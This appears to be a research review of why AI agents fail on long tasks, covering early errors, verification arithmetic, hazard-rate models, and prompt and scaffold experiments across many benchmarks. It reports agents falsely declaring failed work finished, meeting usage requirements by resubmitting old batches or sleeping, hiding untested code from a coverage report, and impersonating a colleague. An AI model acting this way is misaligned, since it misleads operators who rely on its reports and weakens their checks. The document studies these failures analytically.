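One early mistake can make every later step useless, even if the agent does those steps correctly. Zhao and colleagues looked for the error that determined the failure in each of 1,184 failed runs. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

At step 2 of one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there. Unverified assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause.

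The early median is weaker evidence of front-loaded risk than it seems. Fatal errors would also cluster early if the risk were the same at every step, because a run can only be ruined once. If all the runs had lasted 27 steps and two-thirds had failed at a constant rate, the median fatal error would fall at about step 10, only somewhat later than the observed step 7. The stronger evidence against independence is how agents responded to error signals. Before recovery became impossible, they responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

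Wang and colleagues found the same neglect in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In one of their examples, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

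The crash recovery described earlier would not have saved most of these runs. Restoring the agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### A mistaken belief that the work is finished

Suppose an agent makes no errors in the work itself but has a 1% chance after each step of wrongly deciding that it has finished. It will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

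*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case. An agent built on the model qwen3.7-max had a research project to carry out. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis but run no experiments. It announced that the first stage was complete and said it was ready for the next instruction.

More often, agents falsely claim success at the end of a failed attempt. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. The rate was lower in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents wrote code to control a robot. Agents in its three set-ups claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Some of those attempts ended before the agent had made any claim, so more agents may have wrongly believed they had succeeded.

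The opposite mistake also lowers success rates. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites research on agents in physical or simulated environments, where systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some had reached the goal without recognising or reporting it. An outside check on completion could fix either problem, while a more accurate worker might not.

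### Why exact checks make very long runs possible

The benefit of a check depends heavily on when it happens. Take a task of 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success. If the operator can check only the final result, and must start again whenever it is wrong, one success takes about 23,000 complete runs on average, because 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004. If a quick, exact check follows every step, the agent repeats only the steps that fail and needs about 1,010 step attempts in total. The expected work grows exponentially with task length under end-of-run checking, but only in proportion to length under step-by-step checking.

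Programs with good tests, and proofs that a computer can check, suit long runs partly because an exact check stops an error before later work can build on it. The agent must still be able to produce a correct step within a reasonable number of attempts, and someone must have divided the task into steps that can be checked separately. Even if every function passes its tests, the whole program may still not be what the user wanted.

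Agreement between several attempts can sometimes replace an exact check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves to solve with 20 disks. A single unchecked agent would need an error rate per move below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing. The system gave each move to several separate agents, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes.

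Such voting can make very long runs reliable. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is 1/(1 + 99^k). With k = 4 that is about one in 96 million, so a million-move run would succeed about 99% of the time.

If the agents share a misconception, more votes will only confirm it. The puzzle is also an unusually easy case, because its moves are uniform and an ordinary program can solve it.

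### When the check is weak

The verifier in the opening example caught nine errors in ten, which was enough for 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent and verifier succeed only 37% of the time, because on average one error gets through. The run then drifts because the agent treats the error as fact in later steps.

Repeated attempts make a weak check less trustworthy on hard work. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, the probability that the accepted answer is right is

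$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If the check passes 10% of wrong answers (f = 0.1) and the step is easy (p = 0.99), an accepted answer is right with probability 0.999. If only one attempt in ten is right, that probability drops to 0.53. At one attempt in 100 it is 0.09, so about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, because retrying until an answer passes selects for errors the check misses.

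An agent can also tamper with the check, like the one that hid untested code from its coverage report. *Bounded Loops* proposes that a check the working agent can't alter should decide when the work is complete. That prevents tampering, but the paper notes that someone must still measure how often the check accepts bad work. Chen and colleagues point out that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflects weak tests or leaked training data.

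A second model is often a much weaker check than a verifier that catches nine in ten errors. Zhao and colleagues had a model read partial runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of the doomed runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. Its warnings typically came no earlier than the point where recovery became impossible. Even if a check could immediately repair 28.8% of single errors, it would raise the success rate of the 100-step run in the opening example only from 37% to 49%.

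Checking fails partly because the checker often relies on the same information as the worker. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents noticed explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. If two checkers overlook the same errors, adding the second helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

### What these models can and cannot predict

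The simple models are most useful for comparisons. In Ord's model, if an agent's hazard halves at every point in a task, it can handle tasks twice as long at any success rate. The models also explain why repairing errors early helps more than repairing them late. They are much less useful for predicting how reliable an agent will be on a particular job.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

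$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k},$$

where c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if it is smaller. The fitted values clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, k = 0.6 shrinks the 99% horizon from nearly nine minutes to about 31 seconds. METR's own curve fits about as well, yet Ord reports that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than the Weibull curve does. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

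The hazard may only appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. The agent fails a quarter of tasks that take ten minutes, but its success rate is less than a percentage point lower on 110-minute tasks than on 100-minute ones, because it already fails nearly all of the harder kind at 100 minutes. The overall hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kinds of curve fitted by METR and the Weibull analysis cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

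Repeated runs of the same tasks can test whether the hazard rises with time. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The two probabilities stay equal when averaged over tasks with different hazards, provided the mix doesn't change with length. If both runs succeed more often than a single run on tasks twice as long, the hazard is neither constant nor falling. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, they did so for nine of ten leading models, but for none when the analysis kept only tasks with times measured from human attempts.

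Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a run or that difficulty rises faster with task length for agents than for people. METR's data can't separate these explanations, because each task appears at only one length.

Researchers can also try to predict long runs from short tests, without any theory of failure. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, but their predictions had large error bars. Chen and colleagues describe it as an open question whether any general theory can predict the reliability of long runs. Researchers would need to run the same task many times at several lengths to distinguish between Zhao's two readings.

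## Experiments that change the prompt or the push to continue

Agents give up early far more often on long tasks than on short ones. *SkillHorizon* (2026) examined failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 47.5% on the largest, the agent had done less than a quarter of the work and had more than 60% of its budget left. The easiest remedy is to change the wording by describing the goal differently, stating the budget, or telling the agent to keep going. To test whether a change helps, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, several times each.

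### A judge with hidden preferences

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes a task built for experiments of this kind. A judge model scores poems against a rubric of stylistic features inspired by a particular poet, such as Milton. The agent can't see the rubric. It writes instructions for composing poems, another model follows them, and the judge scores the results. Each scored poem uses one of the agent's fixed number of labels. The agent can submit batches of any size, guess which features score well, and try again. It then submits a final set of instructions, which the researchers test on new topics.

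Because some judges are harder to please than others, the researchers convert the judge's mean score S to a common scale:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_1 - S_0}$$

Here S₀ is the score of poems written without guidance, and S₁ is the score when the writer of the instructions can read the rubric. An agent that learns nothing gets 0, and one that does as well as an agent with the rubric gets 1. Values above 1 are possible.

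Agents left much of their budget unused. When the researchers raised the budget, agents used more labels in total but a smaller share of the budget. In June 2026 the same group published a follow-up that tested ways to get agents to continue for longer. It splits a run's performance into efficiency (how much the score rises per label) and propensity (how many labels the agent uses before it stops). For example, an agent that gains 0.04 per 100 labels and stops after 500 of its 1,000 labels scores 0.2. It could reach 0.4 by gaining twice as much per label or by using all 1,000 labels at the same rate.

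Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge in most of the experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. The experiments used five judges and label budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with several runs for each judge.

### Saying that a high score is possible

The researchers wrote two short notes that they could add to the prompt. In the feasibility note, they told the agent that it could learn the judge's preferences from the feedback, that some instructions would average around 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of about 4 was far from the best. In the strategy note, they advised it to look for different kinds of hypothesis, run controlled comparisons and check promising results carefully.

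With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding the feasibility note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412. For Opus 4.6, the two notes together improved scores at every budget without increasing the number of labels used. With a budget of 10,000, runs with the notes stopped after using fewer labels than runs without them.

In the study's terms, the notes raised efficiency but did not change propensity. But the prompted agents used about 1.3 times as many tokens, because they thought more about each label. For an operator who pays for tokens, the improvement would therefore be smaller than the increase in labels.

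The researchers added a long passage to the prompt that told the agent to really try and explained what really trying means, without mentioning the task. The addition had no positive effect.

The difference may come from how an agent should interpret failure. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a work of economic theory, points out that a failed attempt is ambiguous when nobody knows how hard the problem is. The approach may be wrong, or the problem may just be hard. Suppose an agent starts out 50% confident that much better instructions exist, and thinks that each batch would have a 10% chance of finding them if they do. After 20 unsuccessful batches, its confidence should be

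$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{20}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.5} \approx 0.11,$$

and stopping looks sensible. If the agent knows that better instructions exist, the same 20 failures are a reason to try a different approach. A plea for effort doesn't change the estimate at all.

This explanation fits the extra thinking per label, but the researchers did not measure what the agents believed. The note also included a target number, which might have helped by itself.

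*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) offers similar anecdotal evidence from mathematics. An agent spent eight hours on one problem under a "TryHarder" routine without solving it. Someone then asked what kind of problem it was and had the agent list the possible levels of attack. The agent found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. This is only one problem, and the agent could draw on its eight hours of earlier work.

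### Making the agent continue

The hidden-judge researchers also changed what happened when the agent tried to finish. In the "work harder" loop, the scaffold saved the submission and told the agent to think of new hypotheses and keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 labels, the agent eventually replied that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept answering the messages but stopped using labels, with more than half the budget left on average. Better results were probably still possible, since other methods scored higher with the same budget.

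Under a second scaffold, agents were told that the final evaluation would unlock only after they had used 95% of their labels. The agents used them, but late in the run they submitted very large batches of instructions they had already tested, which was an easy way to meet the requirement.

Handoff and frequent compaction worked best. Handoff combined with the two notes roughly doubled the baseline score at every budget, and handoff alone helped too, though less. Both methods shorten the text the agent reads, and the researchers suspect that a long context makes an agent put in less effort.

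The prompted agents already used nearly all of a 1,000-label budget, so the researchers used that budget to test whether the gain came only from using more labels. They ran five agents in succession, telling each that it had 200 labels and starting the next when those were gone. Scores still rose, and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. With a budget of 100 labels, restarting after every 10 gave better results than restarting after every 20, and both beat not restarting. Restarting seems to make the agent analyse each result for longer, so how the gain splits between efficiency and propensity depends on whether one counts labels or tokens.

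All these results come from one kind of task, with fifteen runs spread over five judges, or about three runs per judge. Combining handoff and notes beat the baseline for all five judges, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but five poetry rubrics are weak evidence about software or scientific research. In most runs, the judge was also the same model as the agent, which may have made the judge's preferences easier to guess. The researchers call the results an existence proof. Newer models may also respond differently. Fulcrum had earlier found that Claude Fable 5 did better than every other model with few labels but did not improve at the largest budget.

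Other experiments with a push to continue have given mixed results. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Gemma 3 12B, attempt 62 tasks on websites. Whenever it declared a task complete, the scaffold told it to pause and think again. Success rose from 23% to at least 28%, or about three more tasks. Using a similar number of tokens to think longer before each action gained less than 3%, probably because thinking alone brings no new information from the website. Too many repeated checks confused the model, and it sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

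On open-ended work, pushing an agent to continue can use up its budget without improving the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits for each of two research projects, and encouraged them to use whatever was left. Both agents finished with over half the credits unspent. The agents were also required to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing agent approved an earlier start. This did not help either, and one agent settled on a method after five hours. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop that restarted it if it stopped early, it spent all $3,000 in just over two days. The paper it produced had many of the same faults as before, including experiments too small to support its conclusions.

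### Stated budgets and requested durations

Telling an agent how much budget remains is milder than ordering it to continue. In 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues studied agents that answer questions by searching the web (*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*). An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether the limit was 30 or 100. When the scaffold showed the remaining budget after every step, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. The scaffold also gave advice on how to search at each budget level, so the budget display may not account for all of the improvement.

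Such a gain can easily mislead, as an experiment with a placebo shows. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had an open model repair faulty Python functions under a token limit that allowed about two attempts. Some runs included a sentence stating the limit, while others included an unrelated sentence of similar length, which said the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. Each condition covered 136 tasks with four runs per task.

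| Condition | Runs that repaired the function |
|---|---|
| No limit enforced, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| No limit enforced, budget sentence | 76.5% |
| Limit enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Limit enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit enforced, budget sentence | 57.9% |

Nabi and colleagues found that stating the budget raised success by 4.4 points, a statistically significant gain, but an unrelated sentence used as a control raised it by 7.2. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the control, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. A running countdown did no better than an irrelevant message at each turn. The unrelated sentence mentioned evaluation, which might have affected the model, and the researchers tested only one such wording.

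The two studies are compatible. In the search experiment, the agents stopped with most of their allowance left, so a reminder could change what they did. In the repair experiment, about 40% of the runs with the budget sentence ran out of tokens, and knowing the limit could not give the agents another attempt. Even when agents can continue, the extra work may be useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source that repeatedly failed to provide the information they needed. Agents that knew their budget answered around the eighth action when they had eight and around the sixteenth when they had sixteen. They made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often.

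An operator can also ask the agent to work for a set length of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) added one sentence asking the agent to work for the full stated time, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. They tested 222 tasks at three durations each. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol five times and Fable 1.9 times. Most of the difference between Astra and Fable remained after their scaffolds were swapped, so it comes mainly from the models.

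Fable responded much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. The researchers estimate that a request 16 times longer made it work about eight times longer on those tasks, but only about 1.6 times longer on the rest. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it varied the time limit on 26 open-ended engineering tasks. Claude models stopped on their own after using about the same share of the time allowed, and every model scored higher with more time.

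A run of the right length can still contain idle time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. As with the label gate, the agent met a usage requirement without doing more of the task.

### Permission to stop and longer instructions

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analyses that the agent should stop because an early stage has failed. In one condition, the agent was told that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on tasks that it should stop rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on tasks that it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. A repeat experiment with a paraphrased instruction found nearly the same shift. The instruction did not improve DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on tasks that it should stop, which remained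 at 23%.

If stopping a good run is as bad as letting a bad one continue, then by Astra's figures the instruction is worth using when more than about a fifth of an operator's jobs should be stopped. Below that share, it would end more good runs than bad ones.

Adding background information to the prompt has had less effect. Many programmers keep a file of standing guidance that a coding agent reads before each job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents. The agents generally followed the guidance, tested more and explored more widely, which raised the cost, but success rates did not change significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, and ruled out effects larger than 10 to 15 points. When the agents failed, it was mostly in designing and connecting the new code, and knowing more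 about the project didn't fix that. These files describe a project that the agent can inspect for itself, so the results don't show that specifying what the user wants is unhelpful.

### Was the ability there all along?

A higher score under a new prompt shows that the model already had the ability only if the prompt didn't supply part of the answer. As an extreme example, if the operator pasted the rubric into the prompt for the hidden-judge task, the agent would score about 1, but this wouldn't show that it could discover the judge's preferences.

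The feasibility note revealed much less. It didn't describe what the judge liked, so GPT-5.5 had to discover those features itself with the same budget of 1,000 labels, which it was already able to do before the note was added. But the note did state where the top of the scale was and that a score of 4 was poor. An agent without the note has to work this out from noisy feedback, and GPT-5.5's low score without it suggests that it did so badly. On a real project, recognising that a much better result is possible is often part of the job. An operator who wants a faster program may not know how fast it could be, and so can't honestly write the sentence that helped most.

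Two further tests would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers could give the same note to agents whose judge has no learnable preferences, to see whether the note makes them waste labels or falsely claim success. They could also remove the note's numbers and keep only the statement that improvement is possible. The unsuccessful plea for effort is a partial control, since it shows that extra text alone doesn't produce the gain, but the original researchers gave no figures for it.

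The restarts are better evidence of unused ability. Each new agent received only what earlier agents had written and measured, so the restarts added no outside information about the judge. The higher scores show that the same model could learn more from the same number of labels if it used more than twice as many tokens.

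## Experiments that change the scaffold

If a scaffold contributes to performance, a model should score higher on the same tasks in a better scaffold. Four comparisons published between December 2025 and July 2026 tested this, and their results range from no detectable difference to a near doubling of the score. Scores also vary slightly when an agent repeats the same tasks in the same scaffold, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

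### Claude Code and Codex against two simpler scaffolds

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering, so measuring their models in general scaffolds could make the models look weaker than they are. In February 2026, METR published a check of whether this happens.

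| Scaffold | How it works | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent acts, sees the result and repeats | No particular family |
| Triframe | Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several raters compare them. Only the top-rated action goes ahead | Reasoning models in general |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct, with a better file-editing tool and much longer instructions | OpenAI's |
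| Claude Code | A simple main loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan, also with much longer instructions | Anthropic's |

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and compared the result with an earlier measurement in ReAct. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and compared the result with the model's performance in Triframe. METR modified Claude Code and Codex slightly, for example by telling the agent how many tokens it had left. It also corrected the scores where the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

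Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. For each sample, the analyst simulates a repeat of the experiment by drawing at random from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. By the usual standard of significance, a scaffold would have to win about 97.5% of the samples to count as better. Claude Code won about half, which doesn't favor either scaffold. Codex lost about 85%, which is weak evidence that it was worse than Triframe.

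These percentages don't measure the size of the difference between the scaffolds. Two scaffolds can split the samples evenly because they are equally good or because the data are too noisy to tell them apart. METR's time horizons have wide margins of error, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either scaffold.

Claude Code might also have needed more tokens than METR allowed. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per run in either scaffold, and its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

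The run transcripts suggest why a commercial scaffold might not help an unattended agent. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries in a script that didn't print the answers. METR thinks that extra prompting to keep the agents from giving up early might have improved the results moderately.

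METR's preliminary measurements suggest that it compared each product with the better of its own two scaffolds for the model being tested. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. METR's earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major gains either. METR did not test OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may work much better in Codex.

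### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Jason Starace, an independent researcher, found much larger differences in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

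- ReAct.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a gap of 28 percentage points. Before collecting data, Starace published a prediction that Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 would depend less on the scaffold than the two weaker Claude models. The Claude results on Level 1 fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, and Starace rejected the prediction.

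That rejection relies on scaffolds with different tools. The ReAct agent had an interactive web browser and no text editor, whereas the other two had web search and a text editor. The table shows how much the Level 2 gaps shrink when only the two scaffolds with the same tools are compared.

| Model | Gap across all three scaffolds (points) | Gap between the two with equal tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
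| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With equal tools, the Claude models fit the rejected prediction on Level 2 as well, but Gemini did clearly better in the planner-then-executor scaffold. Haiku did far worse in that scaffold, perhaps because no rater could send back an answer based on a bad plan. The small gap for Opus doesn't show that its tools caused the other 27 points, because both of the better scaffolds also separate planning from acting. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

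A software fault makes the 28-point figure even less certain. During the runs, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own client software couldn't read, and 314 attempts failed, all of them with Claude models in the two scaffolds with web search. The figures above exclude these attempts. If they are counted as failures, Opus's gap falls to 14 points. Excluding them may inflate the scores of those two scaffolds, because the fault occurred after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the context. This removal tends to happen in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions.

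Starace also turned off the models' reasoning to control costs, although the original plan was to leave it on. A model that can't reason before it acts has more to gain from a scaffold that makes it plan. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern in coding. Turning off reasoning lowered a small Qwen model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a shell, but raised it by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode, another coding agent. The test had only 45 tasks, so chance could explain much of this difference.

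### A near doubling on CORE-Bench

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project at Princeton University, runs many models in the same scaffolds so people can compare their scores. One of its tests, CORE-Bench, gives the agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published by the project's team in December 2025, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the team, ran the same model in Claude Code, it scored 78%. The Claude Code run cost $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run, according to the project's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Neither figure includes a discount for cached text.

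Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The team had set the accepted range for each answer by running the paper's code three times, so when the results were identical, the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. After checking by hand, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to 95%, with two tasks still unsolved.

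Only the rise from 42% to 78% reflects the change of scaffold. The further rise to 95% comes from fixing errors in the test, and those errors may also have lowered the CORE-Agent score. Comparing 42% with 95% would therefore exaggerate the effect of Claude Code.

The gain also varied between models. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1's fell from 51% to 42%. These scores come from single runs of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 lost only four tasks, which could be chance, whereas Opus 4.5 gained 16.

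The team offered two tentative explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, the original 42% was low because CORE-Agent was a poor baseline, and there is nothing special about Claude Code.

### Similar pass rates and very different token counts

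*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared costs as well as scores. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, attempted 50 command-line tasks once in each of three open-source scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
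|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

Success rates differed by at most 8 points for either model, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev included the tokens from failed attempts, so this measure roughly reflects what an operator pays for each success.

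However, the token count for Goose is suspiciously low. With Qwen, it averages about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or about 750 for each of 18 turns. Liu and Han found that instructions and tool definitions alone, which a scaffold normally resends with every call, take up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 7,000 in OpenCode. Goose also loads a list of the project's files, so its actual total could hardly be as low as 750 per turn. Its counter probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev mention accounting differences as a possible factor but consider the ratio robust because it uses each scaffold's own total. If those totals count different things, the ratio doesn't measure relative token use.

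The scaffolds also had different limits. Goose and OpenHands had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode could continue until the 15-minute time limit. This difference matters less because most of OpenCode's attempts ended before 40 turns.

Liu and Han calculated cost the same way for every scaffold and found smaller differences. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A short prompt didn't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it sends the shortest instructions, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

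Vats and Golev also found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped without claiming success. In 14 of 100 attempts with OpenHands, the agent declared the work finished when it had failed, which never happened with the other two scaffolds. An operator who returns in the morning would much rather find an unfinished run than one wrongly declared finished. But the classification depends on a recorded "finish" signal, so part of the contrast may come from how each scaffold records the end of a run.

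### Why the results differ

Liu and Han measured how much of a typical scaffold effect is chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same agent. Changing the model reversed 26%. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. By this standard, luck could explain much of what people credit to scaffolds, but not Opus 4.5's 36-point gain on CORE-Bench.

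The quality of the baseline explains some of the larger gaps. The products METR tested had to beat scaffolds that already worked well, whereas CORE-Agent seems to have held Opus 4.5 back. Connecting a scaffold badly to a test can lower its score more than any design choice. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found substantial differences between seven scaffolds with the model held fixed, but Liu and Han point out that one scaffold there scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. An automatically improved scaffold also did better in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, but it had been improved using feedback from the same tasks.

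A model may also do better in the scaffold its developer trained it for. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Evidence from finished products is mixed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' own scaffolds with Inspect, a general-purpose one, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's scaffold than in Inspect, but GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

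Some models do perform much worse in one scaffold than in others, and averages can hide this. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks. The scaffolds' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% in Claude Code and between 62.4% and 65.3% in the other four. GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar drop. Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average by only 0.01 points.

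Sometimes a small technical detail of the scaffold lowers a model's score. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds they tested. OpenCode limits the length of each response and ended the attempt when this model reached the limit, whereas Claude Code told the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

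That lead shrank to under 2 points on the easier tasks, so the kind of work matters as well as the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scaffolds on a wider range of work, using six benchmarks, from software repair to simulated projects lasting several days. The ranking of the scaffolds again changed with both the model and the benchmark. Agents did not always solve the most tasks in the scaffold where they most reliably finished without crashing.

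Grading can create a difference between scaffolds even when the work is equally good. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because it left out a source. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for that reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. This difference would matter to an operator who needed the sources, but it is weak evidence of which scaffold makes the agent better at choosing restaurants.

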